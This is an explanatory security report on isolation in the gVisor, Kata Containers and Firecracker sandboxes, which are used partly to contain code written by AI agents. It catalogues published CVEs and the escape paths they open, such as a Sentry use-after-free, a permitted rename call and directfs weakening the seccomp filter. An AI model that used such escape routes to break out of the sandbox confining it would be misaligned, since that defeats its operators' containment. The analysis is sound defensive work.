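# Documented escapes and isolation weaknesses in gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker

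## How the three sandboxes work and what counts as an escape

gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker are open-source programs for running code that the owner of a machine does not trust. Each of them puts more between that code and the machine than an ordinary Linux container does. Cloud providers run their customers' programs in them, and AI companies use them for downloaded models, model-serving software and code that AI agents write. Google developed gVisor. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Firecracker and has run its Lambda and Fargate services on it since 2018, as Jain noted in *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020). An open-source community maintains Kata.

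The three sandboxes are different kinds of software. gVisor is a substitute kernel. Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor (VMM), a program that sets up a virtual machine and emulates its devices. Kata is a container runtime, a program that starts containers on request, and it relies on a separate VMM, which may be Firecracker.

### The ordinary container and its single kernel

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware, and it opens files, sends packets and starts processes for every other program. Programs reach it through system calls, of which Linux has about 350. On a typical server, a manager called containerd downloads an image (a program packaged with the files it needs) and calls a runtime named runc. According to Kata Containers, runc sets up the isolation and then starts the program inside it. Namespaces limit which files, processes and network interfaces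 the program can name. Cgroups cap its memory and processor time, and a seccomp filter limits which system calls it may make.

The program still runs on the kernel of the host, the machine and operating system underneath, as does every other container there. containerd's published threat model names the host kernel as the primary security boundary. MIT's lecture notes *Containers and virtual machines* (2025) state that Docker's standard filter blocks 44 system calls, leaving more than 300 open, and that researchers find new privilege-raising bugs in the Linux kernel every year. An operator can tighten the filter, but only for a program whose needs are known and narrow. A filter loose enough for most programs exposes most of the kernel, which is why gVisor's developers describe a workload under such a filter as one system call away from compromising the host.

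### Four routes for one file read

When a program in a runc container opens a file, the host kernel looks up the name in the container's namespace, checks permissions and returns a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. The program then makes a second call to read the file, and the kernel copies the contents into the program's memory. The program has only the privileges that runc left it, but the host kernel code that handles its calls runs with full privileges.

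gVisor puts a second kernel in the way. This is the Sentry, which reimplements Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems and networking in Go, a language that prevents most memory-corruption bugs. The Sentry runs on the host as an ordinary process. When the program tries to open its file, gVisor intercepts the call, by default with a mechanism named Systrap that uses seccomp to catch calls. An alternative mechanism uses KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines with the processor's help. Either way the Sentry handles the call in its own code and never forwards it as it stands. Many calls end there. A program that requests its process number gets an answer from the Sentry's own table, and the host kernel has no record of that process.

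The Sentry normally cannot open a file stored on the host, because it has access only to an empty file system and its seccomp filter blocks it from opening anything. Instead, it sends a request to the Gofer, a companion process on the host with somewhat more privilege. The Gofer opens the file and returns a descriptor, and the Sentry reads through that descriptor by calling the host kernel directly. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry may open files itself when the directfs option is on.

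Kata gives each pod its own real Linux kernel. A pod is one or more containers that run together under Kubernetes, the most common system for managing containers across many machines. Kata's runtime starts a VMM, which boots a virtual machine. Red Hat explains that a program inside the virtual machine, called the Kata agent, receives commands from the host over a virtual socket and starts the containers. The operating system and programs inside the virtual machine are called the guest.

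The guest's instructions run directly on the processor, so the host can't rely on inspecting them to isolate the guest. Much of the isolation comes instead from a second layer of address translation. The guest kernel maps its programs' addresses to what it treats as physical addresses, and tables controlled by the host map those to real memory. The host's tables contain entries only for that guest's share of memory, and the guest can neither see nor change them. When the guest needs something it cannot do alone, control passes to the host. There, KVM handles processors and memory from inside the host kernel, while the VMM, a process with one thread for each virtual processor, does most of the input and output, according to *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues, 2023).

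In Kata, the program's system call goes first to the guest kernel, which has full privileges inside the virtual machine but none outside it. If Kata shares the container's files through virtio-fs, the guest kernel places a request in a queue in shared memory. (Virtio is the standard for such queues between a guest and its emulated devices.) A host process named virtiofsd picks up the request and opens the file through the host kernel. According to Kata Containers' *Storage*, the runtime starts one virtiofsd for each virtual machine. Virtiofsd's documentation, quoted in the Kata Containers threat model, says the process has to run as root, though it makes the shared directory its entire file system and filters its own system calls. An operator can instead supply a virtual disk, which does not use virtiofsd.

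For storage, Firecracker gives the guest only a virtual disk. The guest kernel manages the file system itself, translates file names into block numbers and requests those blocks. A thread in the Firecracker process reads them from a host file that serves as the disk. The host kernel therefore receives reads at positions in one file, never a path that the guest chose. According to the MIT notes, Firecracker uses this design because a disk only offers numbered 4-kilobyte blocks to read and write, whereas a file system would require the host to handle directories, links, renames and files of changing length correctly for a hostile guest.

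The Firecracker process has few privileges. A separate program, the jailer, starts as root, makes a new directory and copies Firecracker into it. According to the Firecracker documentation, the jailer then limits the process's view of the file system to that directory, applies cgroups, creates the device files for KVM and networking, and switches to an unprivileged user before it launches Firecracker. Firecracker applies a separate seccomp filter to each kind of thread before any guest code runs, though it installs no default filters in debug builds.

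### What stands after the first layer falls

An attacker escapes a sandbox by starting inside it and running code on the host, outside every layer of the sandbox. A single kernel bug can be enough to escape an ordinary container. With gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker, an attacker who exploits a kernel bug still has to take further steps to escape.

| Sandbox | First layer to break | What the attacker then holds | What still stands |
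|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Host kernel | The host | Nothing |
| gVisor | Sentry | A host process with minimal privileges and an isolated view of files | Seccomp filter and namespaces, with the host kernel behind them |
| Kata | Container inside the guest | The guest, including its kernel and the Kata agent | The virtual machine, then whatever confines the VMM or virtiofsd |
| Firecracker | Boundary between the guest and the Firecracker process | An unprivileged host process in the jailer's directory | The jail and seccomp filters, with the host kernel behind them |

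Kata's row starts one step further in because Kata sets up an ordinary container inside the virtual machine. Avrahami (2020), in *Escaping Virtualized Containers*, therefore split an attack on Kata into two stages, escaping the container and then the virtual machine. A Firecracker guest may also run such a container, but Firecracker does not provide it.

Some flaws let an attacker skip a layer in the table. When Kata uses QEMU, the oldest and largest VMM it supports, the host side of both the default network device and the virtual socket runs in the Linux kernel for speed. A flaw in either would let an attacker in the guest get into the host kernel without going through the QEMU process. Firecracker handles both devices in its own process, but like every VMM that Kata supports, it still depends on KVM, which is host kernel code.

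The number of permitted system calls gives a rough idea of how much of the host kernel each sandbox leaves exposed. The MIT notes, drawing on a 2020 comparison by Anjali and colleagues, give 36 for Firecracker and between 53 and 68 for the Sentry. These figures are old, and they understate the exposure of any VMM, because one of the permitted calls, ioctl, leads to the whole of KVM's interface. Code size is a similarly rough measure and also favours Firecracker, which has about 50,000 lines of Rust, another memory-safe language, against 1.4 million lines of C for QEMU. Firecracker has also grown since Jain counted five emulated devices in 2020. A more recent Firecracker feature list adds a source of random numbers, persistent memory and memory that operators can attach while the guest runs.

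gVisor's developers give two answers to whether a virtual machine isolates better than gVisor. In their introduction for security researchers, they call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation. In their security model, they warn that emulating a device can be more complex than serving a system call, and that the process doing it often runs without a sandbox of its own. Both can be true, and the second explains why it matters which VMM Kata uses.

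Kata Containers supports QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor, Firecracker and a built-in VMM called Dragonball. Its users are therefore exposed to flaws in the chosen VMM and KVM, as well as any in Kata's own runtime and agent. Bugs in virtiofsd do not affect Kata on Firecracker, which has no virtio-fs. When a VMM has a flaw, its developers release a fix first, and Kata then adopts it in its own release. Kata's documentation lists Firecracker 1.12.1 as the version in its release, while AWS reported in January 2026 that a jailer flaw affected versions 1.13.1 and earlier. Whether a Kata installation is exposed to that flaw depends on whether it uses the jailer and who else can log in to the host, and its operator has to check both projects' advisories to find out.

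### How gVisor classifies flaws

Of the three projects, gVisor publishes the most explicit rules for classifying flaws by their effect and by where the attack starts. Its *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* lists ten classes, from most to least severe.

| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Escape | The attacker runs arbitrary code on the host |
| HostLeak | The attacker reads host files, or details about them, that the sandbox should not see |
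| Exfil | Data leaves the sandbox against its configuration, for example into a host directory that nobody shared |
| Lateral | The attacker runs code in another sandbox on the same host |
| HostDoS | The attacker crashes or disables the host |
| PeerDoS | The attacker crashes other sandboxes on the host |
| InternalEsc | The attacker becomes root inside the same sandbox |
| InternalRead | The attacker reads what root inside the same sandbox could read |
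| SelfDoS | The attacker crashes only the sandbox the attack runs in |
| Integrity | gVisor handles data differently from Linux, so that a database, say, stores wrong records |

The classes through PeerDoS cross the sandbox boundary, and those from InternalEsc onward stay within it. To count as an Escape, an attack must get through gVisor's Sentry and then the Linux restrictions around it, so taking over the Sentry alone does not qualify. The developers consider that a notable bug, but they designed gVisor on the assumption that it will sometimes happen.

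The policy also ranks attackers by where they start. Remote is the lowest position and can only send network traffic to the sandbox. SandboxUser controls an unprivileged process inside it, and SandboxRoot has root there. SandboxImage supplies the files from which the container starts. SandboxSpec writes the container's configuration, including which host directories it can see. RuntimeFlags sets gVisor's own options for the host, and HostRoot already controls the host. From SandboxUser up, each position includes the powers of the one below it.

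A flaw generally receives a CVE, an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, if it crosses the sandbox boundary, the attacker did not control the sandbox's configuration at the start, and the same thing would not happen in a sandbox other than gVisor. Two of the policy's worked examples show how much this test differs from asking whether an attacker escaped.

In one case, an attacker with root inside a sandbox writes to a file on the host, although the configuration shares no host directory. The starting position is SandboxRoot and the class is Exfil. The flaw gets a CVE because the attacker affects the host from a position that gVisor is meant to contain. It does not count as an escape because the attacker does not run code on the host.

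In the other example, the attacker arranges for the sandbox to have access to the host's Docker control socket, which programs use to start containers through Docker, and then uses it to start containers without gVisor. The policy puts this in the Escape class but gives it no CVE, because a secure deployment never exposes that socket and the same configuration under runc would give the same result.

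These rules are reasonable for a project that cannot control how others configure it, but serious Sentry bugs may have no CVE as a result, so a count based on CVEs may be too low. The policy also allows a failure to be a vulnerability in a service that uses gVisor without being one in gVisor. This could apply to Google's managed Kubernetes service if it failed to enforce its restrictions on what customers may put in a pod's configuration before gVisor receives it.

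### Four different attackers

All three designs defend first against code running inside the sandbox, which may be malicious from the start or a legitimate program that someone has hijacked. In Kata's threat model, either the workload or its user is hostile, and anything on the host or elsewhere in the cluster is an asset to protect. A breakout shows that the barrier itself failed only if the attacker started inside the sandbox.

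Someone who writes the pod specification or supplies the image has more means of attack than a program running inside the pod. gVisor's CVE policy covers hostile images but mostly excludes hostile specifications. In Kata, however, an attack through the specification has been recorded as a vulnerability. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes how Kata versions before 3.31.0 by default let pod authors change virtiofsd's start-up options, which could expose the host's entire file system to the guest. The attacker needs permission to create pods. This account relies on the advisory, and version 3.31.0 fixes the flaw. Any customer could have used it on a platform that accepts customers' pod specifications, but a hostile program inside a pod could not have used it where only the operator writes them.

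The Firecracker jailer flaw mentioned above is not an escape, though it could easily be mistaken for one, because the attacker is a local user on the host who was never in the sandbox. According to AWS's advisory *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), someone with access to the jailer's folder could in certain circumstances cause the jailer to overwrite arbitrary host files. The flaw affects the boundary between users of the host. AWS fixed it in versions 1.13.2 and 1.14.1 and stated that its own services were unaffected because they restrict access to the host and that folder.

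Confidential computing uses processor features to protect a guest from a hostile host, so that a customer need not trust the cloud operator. In Arm's *Confidential Containers*, which builds on Kata, the guest must prove its identity to a separate service before it receives the key to decrypt its own container image. Reshetova and Bilbao explain in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that Linux developers traditionally worried about hostile programs and a limited set of outside attackers, and that confidential guests add further ways to attack. CraftedSignal lists an advisory for a Kata flaw through which an untrusted host could call functions in the guest's memory-management component without authorization and tamper with a confidential guest's memory. This flaw does not matter to an operator who runs Kata only to protect the host, because the attacker already controls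 the host.

### Four grades of demonstration

Evidence that a flaw works also varies in strength. The strongest is its use against a victim in a real attack. Next is a demonstration on a live service, where researchers break a barrier with all of the cloud provider's extra defences in place. A laboratory demonstration, on machines the researchers set up themselves, proves that the flaw is real but doesn't show how common the vulnerable configuration is. The weakest public evidence is an advisory that describes the flaw and its fix, with no published demonstration.

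An advisory published without exploit code may still be based on a working attack, because gVisor requires people who report vulnerabilities to send proof-of-concept code and instructions for running it, neither of which has to become public. A laboratory result also does not automatically apply to a live service. Weissman and colleagues ran attacks against Firecracker that infer secrets from the processor's behaviour, and found that Firecracker itself offered little protection against them. AWS agreed that Firecracker relies on the processor's microcode and on securely configured host and guest systems for that protection, but told the researchers that additional measures kept its own services safe.

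## Flaws in gVisor's user-space kernel, the Sentry

*G-Fuzz* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Sentry supported 260 system calls in a release from January 2021. A hostile program can look for a mistake in any of them. One published flaw, disclosed in October 2026, lets an attacker run code in the Sentry itself. The others crash the Sentry, leak information or give the attacker more power inside the sandbox, though the reach of one is unclear.

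### What Go prevents and what it leaves

Linux is written mostly in C, which does not stop a program from writing past the end of an array or using memory it has already freed, an error called use-after-free. Go prevents the usual forms of both errors. It checks each array access, and an out-of-range index causes a panic, Go's term for a fatal error. Instead of having programmers free memory by hand, Go uses a garbage collector, which reclaims an object once nothing in the program refers to it.

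A kernel cannot keep these protections on everywhere, because some of its work involves raw memory addresses. Go allows such work through its "unsafe" package. gVisor's developers keep all code that uses this package in files whose names end in "unsafe.go", so reviewers know where to look. They also ban C code from the Sentry and restrict outside libraries.

The largest remaining problem is memory that Go does not manage. The Sentry stores its own data in Go objects, but it allocates the workload's memory from a host file called the memory file. Go's garbage collector does not track the use of these pages, so the Sentry keeps a count of the users of each range and frees the range when the count reaches zero. If the count is too low, the Sentry can free pages that are still in use and give them to a new owner, which causes a use-after-free even though the Sentry is written in Go.

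Similarly, Go code writes the page tables, which translate a program's memory addresses into physical ones, but Go's checks do not cover what the processor does when it reads them.

Races, in which two threads access the same data at once, are another source of error. Nabla Containers' *Discussing Exploitation and Priv Escalation* (2018), an analysis by a rival sandbox project, notes that some Go values fill more than one machine word. A badly timed write can combine half of one value with half of another, and the program may then treat memory as the wrong type. Other races leave memory intact but make the program's records inaccurate. Cybersecurity Help's *Race condition in gVisor* (2018) describes one in which the Sentry's cache of file names could stop matching the host's file system.

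Go offers no help at all with a wrong permission check or a weak random number. The code does exactly what the programmer wrote.

### A Linux escape that did not carry over

CVE-2020-14386, a flaw in Linux, shows the benefit of a separate kernel. *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (Voznika, 2020), a post on the gVisor project's blog, explains the flaw. Linux can deliver network packets to a program through a ring buffer, which is memory that the program and the kernel share. The program can ask the kernel to leave free space before each packet. Linux stored the resulting position in a 16-bit number, so a very large request made the position wrap round to a small value. The kernel then wrote up to 10 attacker-controlled bytes outside the buffer.

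The attacker starts inside an ordinary container and needs CAP_NET_RAW, the privilege to send and receive raw packets. Docker gave containers this privilege by default so that tools such as ping would work. The flaw corrupted the host kernel's memory, so it could be enough on its own for an escape. Linux's maintainers have since corrected the faulty calculation.

gVisor never implemented this ring buffer, so a program in the sandbox has no way to reach the faulty Linux code. gVisor also turns off raw sockets, which the ring buffer needs, unless the operator enables them with a separate option. The privilege alone does not suffice. The attack sent packets over the loopback interface, which a machine uses to talk to itself, and in gVisor that traffic stays inside the Sentry's own network stack.

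Voznika also considered what would have happened if the Sentry had contained the same mistake. Go does not check ordinary integer arithmetic for overflow, so the number would have wrapped around, but Go's bounds check would probably have stopped the write that followed. Google Cloud gave the same reason in its own account of the flaw. If the write had succeeded anyway, the attacker would have controlled the Sentry but still faced the restrictions around it.

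Voznika and Google Cloud were defending their own product, and nobody tested the last two arguments because gVisor had no such flaw to test. The first argument is enough, since anyone can confirm from the source code that gVisor lacks the feature. Some of gVisor's safety therefore comes from lacking features, and as a result ping or a packet analyser can fail until an operator turns on raw sockets. The first argument also covers only bugs in Linux's code, and the Sentry has its own bugs.

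### The published flaws

stack.watch's *Google Gvisor*, a page that collects public vulnerability entries, lists nine CVEs for gVisor. Seven concern the Sentry or runsc, the program that starts it. The other two reach the host through the system call filter and the Gofer.

| Flaw | Where the attacker starts | What the attacker gains | How it was shown | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-20168 | A program in the sandbox | A crash | Advisory | 22 August 2018 |
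| CVE-2018-19333 | An unprivileged process in the sandbox | Access to memory of other processes in the same sandbox, including root's | Laboratory, with public code | 1 November 2018 |
| CVE-2023-7258 | Root in the sandbox, with permission to mount | A crash of that sandbox | Advisory | After release 20231120.0 |
| CVE-2024-10026 | Elsewhere on the network | A local IP address and an identifier that lasts until restart | Public code | Patch available |
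| CVE-2024-10603 | Elsewhere on the network | Predictions of port numbers and other packet fields | Public code | Patch available |
| CVE-2025-2713 | An unprivileged local user | Restricted files, possibly the host's | Advisory | Release 20240325.0 |
| CVE-2026-95702 | A process with standard container privileges | Code execution in the Sentry | Advisory | Release 20260831.0 |

The list is probably incomplete because flaws confined to one sandbox normally get no CVE under gVisor's rules. The project's commit history shows that its developers added these rules in January 2024.

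### Miscounted references and reused page tables

CVE-2018-19333 is a reference-counting error in the Sentry's handling of shared memory. Linux lets several processes share a region of memory. When a process requests its deletion, the kernel should keep the region until the last process has detached. In gVisor, every deletion request lowered the region's reference count, even if the region was already marked for deletion. Repeated requests could bring the count to zero while the attacker's process still had access. The Sentry could then give the memory to another process, possibly one running as root inside the sandbox, and the attacker could read and change that process's data there.

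Max Justicz found the flaw and published a demonstration on justi.cz of one process overwriting text in an unrelated Python process. Justicz later noted that this was not a sandbox escape, because root inside gVisor has no access to the host. The CVE entry makes the same point, yet its severity score is 9.8 out of 10, the highest of any gVisor flaw. A 2026 flaw that gives an attacker root on the host scores 8.8, so ranking by score alone would put the two in the wrong order.

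The flaw mattered most where one sandbox held programs from parties that did not trust each other. gVisor isolates whole pods, and only the Sentry separates containers within a pod. A service that ran two customers' programs in one instance would have lost the barrier between them. Nabla Containers saw no reason to panic over the demonstration, but advised running each process in its own gVisor instance for the most isolation.

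CVE-2023-7258 is also a counting error, but with a much milder result. The Sentry counts references to mount points, the places where file systems attach to the directory tree. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-7258* (2024), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, a mistake in that count could cause a panic and kill the sandbox. The flaw affects releases from October 2022 to November 2023. The result is probably milder because mount points are Go objects, so the garbage collector keeps their memory intact even when the count is wrong. In the shared-memory flaw, the count controlled pages that the garbage collector does not protect.

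CVE-2018-20168 is a flaw in how gVisor reused page tables, which form a tree with several levels. The processor caches parts of the upper levels, and gVisor reused the memory of an old table at a different level without clearing that cache. The processor could then interpret the new entries by the old layout, and a crafted program could exploit this to cause a panic about an invalid physical address. An outdated translation can in principle expose somebody else's memory, but stack.watch's entry lists only denial of service.

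### Code execution in the Sentry

CVE-2026-95702 is the most serious published flaw in the Sentry. According to a stack.watch entry dated 9 October 2026, it is a use-after-free in the virtual file system, the layer that passes file operations to the right file system. An attacker can trigger it from an overlay file system inside the sandbox. An overlay places a writable layer over a read-only image, so a container can change files without altering the image. gVisor can keep the changed data in a memory file, and the flaw lets the attacker make the Sentry free that file twice.

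A double free is dangerous because the program may have reallocated the memory before the second free. The second free then releases memory that is still in use, and the program can allocate it again, leaving two parts of the program using the same memory. An attacker who can control what one part writes there may be able to corrupt data the other relies on and redirect the program's execution. Such bugs generally work this way, but the entry gives only the outcome, code execution in the Sentry, and not the steps leading to it.

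An attacker needs only a container's normal privileges. The flaw affects gVisor on all platforms, so using KVM instead of Systrap to intercept system calls does not avoid it. The entry contains no reports of attacks that used the flaw.

In 2018, the Nabla Containers project asked whether an attacker could use the shared-memory bug to execute code in the Sentry, and what they would gain from it. CVE-2026-95702 is a different bug that allows such code execution, which gives the attacker control of the whole sandbox. The Sentry answers every system call in the pod and handles its memory and network traffic, so the attacker can read any container's secrets and give any program false results. This matters a great deal if the pod also holds a trusted helper with credentials, but adds little if it holds only one disposable program that was hostile from the start.

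An attacker who takes over the Sentry has still not escaped to the host. The Sentry runs as an unprivileged user with none of the capabilities into which Linux divides root's power. According to Voznika's 2020 account, it has empty namespaces and a read-only root directory containing only /proc, where Linux publishes information about processes. The seccomp filter checks the arguments of system calls as well as their names, and blocks the Sentry from starting another program, opening a file or creating a socket. Voznika concluded that such an attacker would have much less freedom than a program in an ordinary, uncompromised container.

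That conclusion is weaker if directfs is on, or if the Sentry uses the host's network directly and can therefore create sockets.

To escape, the attacker needs a second weakness, such as a bug in the host kernel that the permitted system calls can reach with permitted arguments. In 2018, Nabla Containers counted 83 permitted calls out of more than 300, compared with 7 in its own sandbox. Most Linux privilege bugs should be out of reach from the Sentry, though Voznika acknowledged that one of the permitted calls might still contain a flaw.

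The attacker could also misuse what the Sentry already has open. In 2020 this included log files, a control channel, the KVM device where gVisor used it, and a network connection. Voznika was most concerned about the network connection. A program in the sandbox normally chooses only the contents of its packets, and the Sentry builds the rest. An attacker who controls the Sentry can write whole packets, including forged addresses, and send them to other machines. This exposes neighbouring systems that trust the local network, and more of the host kernel than Voznika would have liked, but it is not an escape.

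The Gofer is another possible target, since it accepts requests from the Sentry. Hardware side-channel attacks also remain possible, because gVisor relies on the host and the processor to prevent them.

The fix is in release 20260831.0, which, going by the date in its name, came out 39 days before the entry. Operators who update every month probably had it before the flaw became public. Anyone who kept an older version was exposed while attackers could study the fix in gVisor's public source code.

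CVE-2026-95702 was assigned even though gVisor's policy does not count control of the Sentry alone as an escape. People who report a flaw confined to the sandbox can request a CVE through Google's BugHunter programme, but the entry does not include the reason for this one. Without the CVE, operators who rely on CVE scanners would have had no warning of the flaw.

### File permissions before the first fork

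The effect of CVE-2025-2713 is harder to establish because INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the flaw in only two sentences. Unprivileged users could read restricted files because a process "initially ran with root-like permissions until the first fork" (when a process creates a copy of itself). The faulty component is runsc, but that name covers the whole gVisor program, including the part that runs as the Sentry.

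This wording fits a flaw inside the sandbox, such as a container's first process keeping root's powers over the container's own files even though the operator had told gVisor to run it as an ordinary user. It also fits a flaw that lets somebody read the host's files.

Two other entries suggest that the flaw may expose data on the host. *CVE 2025 2713*, from the security company Mondoo, gives a severity score that records a high loss of confidentiality both in the vulnerable system and in others beyond it, with no effect on integrity or availability. If the vulnerable system is the sandbox, the systems beyond it could include the host. Vulners' *Incorrect Privilege Assignment* describes a runsc flaw in nearly the same words and mentions exposed files on the underlying file system. However, it doesn't give the CVE number, and "underlying" can also mean the lower layer of a container's own file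 system.

The evidence suggests but does not establish that the flaw exposed host files. In gVisor's terms, it is either a HostLeak or an InternalRead. It is not an Escape, because none of the entries reports that the attacker could run code on the host or change anything there. The safer assumption is that versions before 20240325.0 may have exposed host files. The CVE entry appeared in March 2025, a year after the date of the fixed release.

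### Leaks from the network stack

gVisor's network stack, called Netstack, runs inside the Sentry, and two CVEs from January 2025 concern the numbers it puts into packets. Every connection carries values that outsiders should not be able to guess. One is the source port, which tells a computer which of its programs should receive a reply.

CVE-2024-10603 allowed an outside attacker to predict source ports and certain other header values in some circumstances. Predictable ports make forgery easier because an attacker who can't see a conversation has to guess the port to insert a false reply, and with some older protocols there is little else to guess. The CVE entry does not report anyone forging traffic this way.

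In CVE-2024-10026, Netstack hashed internal values with a secret before putting the result into packets, but the hashing algorithm was weak and the secrets were too short. A remote attacker could work backwards from the packets to calculate a local IP address and an identifier that stays the same until the next restart. This could help someone recognise the same machine across separate connections, or learn something about a provider's internal network.

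vuln.today's *Gvisor*, another collection of vulnerability entries, reports public exploit code and a patch for both flaws. An attacker needs no account and no foothold in the sandbox. Neither flaw lets anyone run code or read files, so neither is a step towards an escape in the way that control of the Sentry is. Go's checks were irrelevant here, because the program read and wrote only memory that it was entitled to use. In April 2026 a gVisor developer moved the Sentry's security-sensitive random choices to a cryptographic generator, which addresses the same type of weakness. The listed change does not mention either CVE.

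### What fuzzers have found

gVisor's developers look for such errors by fuzzing the Sentry continuously, and they also investigate crashes in production. Fuzzing means running a program on a very large number of generated inputs and watching for failures. For a kernel, each input is a sequence of system calls. Syzkaller, the leading kernel fuzzer, tries to reach as much code as possible.

Li and colleagues built G-Fuzz to reach a chosen piece of code quickly, such as the lines a patch has just changed. This helps companies that run their own modified gVisor, which need to know whether a patch works and whether their changes have introduced new flaws. One such company is Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology firm where some of the researchers worked.

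G-Fuzz first calculates how far each part of gVisor's code is from the target, then favours inputs that get closer. Across six targets, an existing tool, AFLGo, took an average of 68,346 seconds (about 19 hours) per target to calculate the distances. G-Fuzz took 97.1 seconds, largely because it ignores code that cannot lead to the target. It then applies eight rules to infer which system calls matter. It uses these calls 90% of the time at first, then steadily lowers the share to 10% in case the inference was wrong. When it stops making progress towards the target, it switches to exploring new code, and later switches back.

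One of the rules covers code that runs only after an error. Syzkaller usually supplies valid memory addresses, so it rarely tests what happens when the kernel fails to copy data to an address. G-Fuzz adds calls that make memory invalid or change the user, making such failures more likely. Kernel programmers also test these paths less in normal use, and mistakes in them can last for years.

G-Fuzz did better than Syzkaller on 58 of the 59 targets tested, and better than Syz-Go, a version of Syzkaller with AFLGo's methods added, on 53. It was at least twice as fast as both on 32 targets. It also reached five targets that Syzkaller never reached and two that Syz-Go never reached.

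These numbers measure how fast each tool reaches a given place in the code, not how many new vulnerabilities it finds. Li and colleagues report that G-Fuzz found multiple serious vulnerabilities in Ant Group's customised gVisor. Some may have come from Ant Group's own changes, so their number does not indicate how many flaws remain in the version that Google publishes.

Fuzzers detect panics in the Sentry more easily than errors that give the same page in a memory file two owners, which may cause no crash or cause one too late. Justicz's demonstration ended in a panic because the count had fallen below zero, but by then the other process's memory had already changed. Justicz suggested that whenever a count reaches zero, the Sentry could check that no process still has access to the memory, though the check might be too slow for normal use. The slowdown would matter less during fuzzing, where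 the check would turn a silent error into a crash the fuzzer could detect.

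## Flaws where gVisor reaches the host: system call filter and file access

An attacker who controls the Sentry can try to reach the host through the system calls its filter permits or through the Gofer. Researchers have found flaws in both the filter and the Gofer. One Gofer flaw, disclosed in September 2026, let an attacker gain root on the host without first compromising the Sentry.

### What the Sentry may do on the host

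gVisor's security model allows the Sentry three kinds of contact with the host. It can talk to the Gofer over a socket that is already connected. It can read and write packets on a virtual network device. It can also make a small set of system calls, such as those for copying and closing file descriptors, coordinating threads, setting timers and handling signals.

The seccomp filter blocks all other calls. If it mistakenly allows a file operation, the Sentry still cannot reach any host files because its root directory is empty.

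In August 2018 the Sentry did not yet have an empty root directory. The host's file system was visible to it, so a mistake in the system call filter had serious consequences.

### The permitted rename call

Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero security team found that gVisor's system call filter allowed renameat, a call that renames or moves a file. Horn (2018), in *gVisor Sentry Invalid Access Vulnerability*, used a debugger to make a running Sentry issue the call, which renamed a file in the host's root directory. The flaw is listed as CVE-2018-16359.

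Horn tested in a laboratory what a compromised Sentry could do, but did not take over the Sentry from inside a container. A real attacker would have needed another bug to do so. The entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2018-16359 Detail*, omits this condition and reads as though any attacker in the sandbox could rename host files.

The Sentry also needed permission to change the file. Horn's test machine used host networking, which at the time gave the Sentry full capabilities on the host. Without it, ordinary file permissions might have protected many files, although Horn did not limit the rename problem to that setting. Where permissions allowed, an attacker could have disabled the host by moving files the host needs. The attacker could also conceivably have executed code if a privileged program later loaded a file the attacker had put in place.

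gVisor's developers fixed the filter by 23 August 2018, according to OSV's *CVE-2018-16359* (2018). That was within two weeks of the date on Horn's test files, and about ten days before the report became public. By 2020 the Sentry had the nearly empty root directory that Voznika described, so the same slip in the filter would have exposed far less. Someone who takes over the Sentry today through CVE-2026-95702 would need a new gap of this kind to get any further.

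### Direct file access

Google originally built the Gofer, a trusted helper outside the sandbox, to hold the passwords and keys that its internal services needed to access files in remote storage. The Sentry could not hold them because it shares an execution context with the untrusted program. When Google released gVisor to the public, it kept the same design for files on the local disk, even though there were no keys to protect and every file operation still required an exchange of messages with the Gofer.

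Directfs removes most of these exchanges by letting the Sentry open files itself. *Goferless Filesystem Available* (Ranjan, 2023) announced it in March 2023 as an option for early adopters, and it was the default by June (gVisor, 2023). The Gofer now opens every file only if an operator turns directfs off.

With directfs enabled, the Gofer still assembles the container's directory tree in its own mount namespace. It then gives the Sentry a file descriptor for each mount point, and the Sentry opens files relative to those descriptors.

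| | Directfs off | Directfs on (the default) |
|---|---|---|
| Process that opens files | Gofer | Sentry |
| Seccomp filter on the Sentry | Blocks file system operations | Allows calls that open files and create directories, with limits |
| Sentry's privileges | Fewer capabilities | The Gofer's capabilities, including two that bypass file permission checks |
| Sentry's own root directory | Empty | Empty |
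| Main protection for other host files | The filter and the Gofer's checks | Linux's file system isolation |

The filter's limits matter because openat, the main new call, accepts a path, which can lead to an unexpected location. The Sentry must set a flag that refuses symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location. It cannot reach /proc through these calls, and gVisor checks at startup that the Sentry has not inherited a descriptor for any other host directory. Linux's mount isolation is meant to stop the Sentry from climbing above the top of the container's directory tree.

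In gVisor's benchmarks, directfs made a call that looks up a file's details more than twice as fast. Real workloads gained less, with total running time falling by 12% and the time to load Ruby by 17%.

The 2023 announcement says that directfs does not compromise security, but acknowledges that gVisor now relies less on its filter and more on Linux's file system isolation. gVisor's *Filesystem*, the current documentation, says that turning directfs off increases security. Google Cloud had earlier justified the Gofer by saying that the Sentry cannot be trusted with direct access to files. The announcement's acknowledgement and the documentation's statement are easier to defend than the claim that directfs does not compromise security. Horn's rename flaw depended on a permissive filter and on visible host files. Directfs deliberately makes the filter permissive, so protection depends on keeping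 the host's files out of view. If Linux's mount isolation had a bug, an attacker who controlled the Sentry could try to exploit it, whereas the stricter filter would block the calls needed to reach it.

None of the nine gVisor CVEs that stack.watch lists mentions directfs, so directfs reduces the safety margin but is not a known vulnerability. Some operators still prefer to keep that margin. Dangerzone (2024), a project that turns suspicious documents into safe copies, disabled directfs because it has little need for the extra speed. Etienne Perot, who also works on gVisor, wrote the change. Dangerzone's developers had to re-enable directfs in October 2024 because disabling it caused a problem on Tails, a privacy-focused operating system that strictly limits how processes can inspect each other. They disabled it again three weeks later.

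### Two flaws in the Gofer

The Gofer acts on the host at the request of a process that gVisor's threat model treats as untrustworthy. A mistake in the Gofer can therefore let an attacker bypass both the Sentry and its system call filter.

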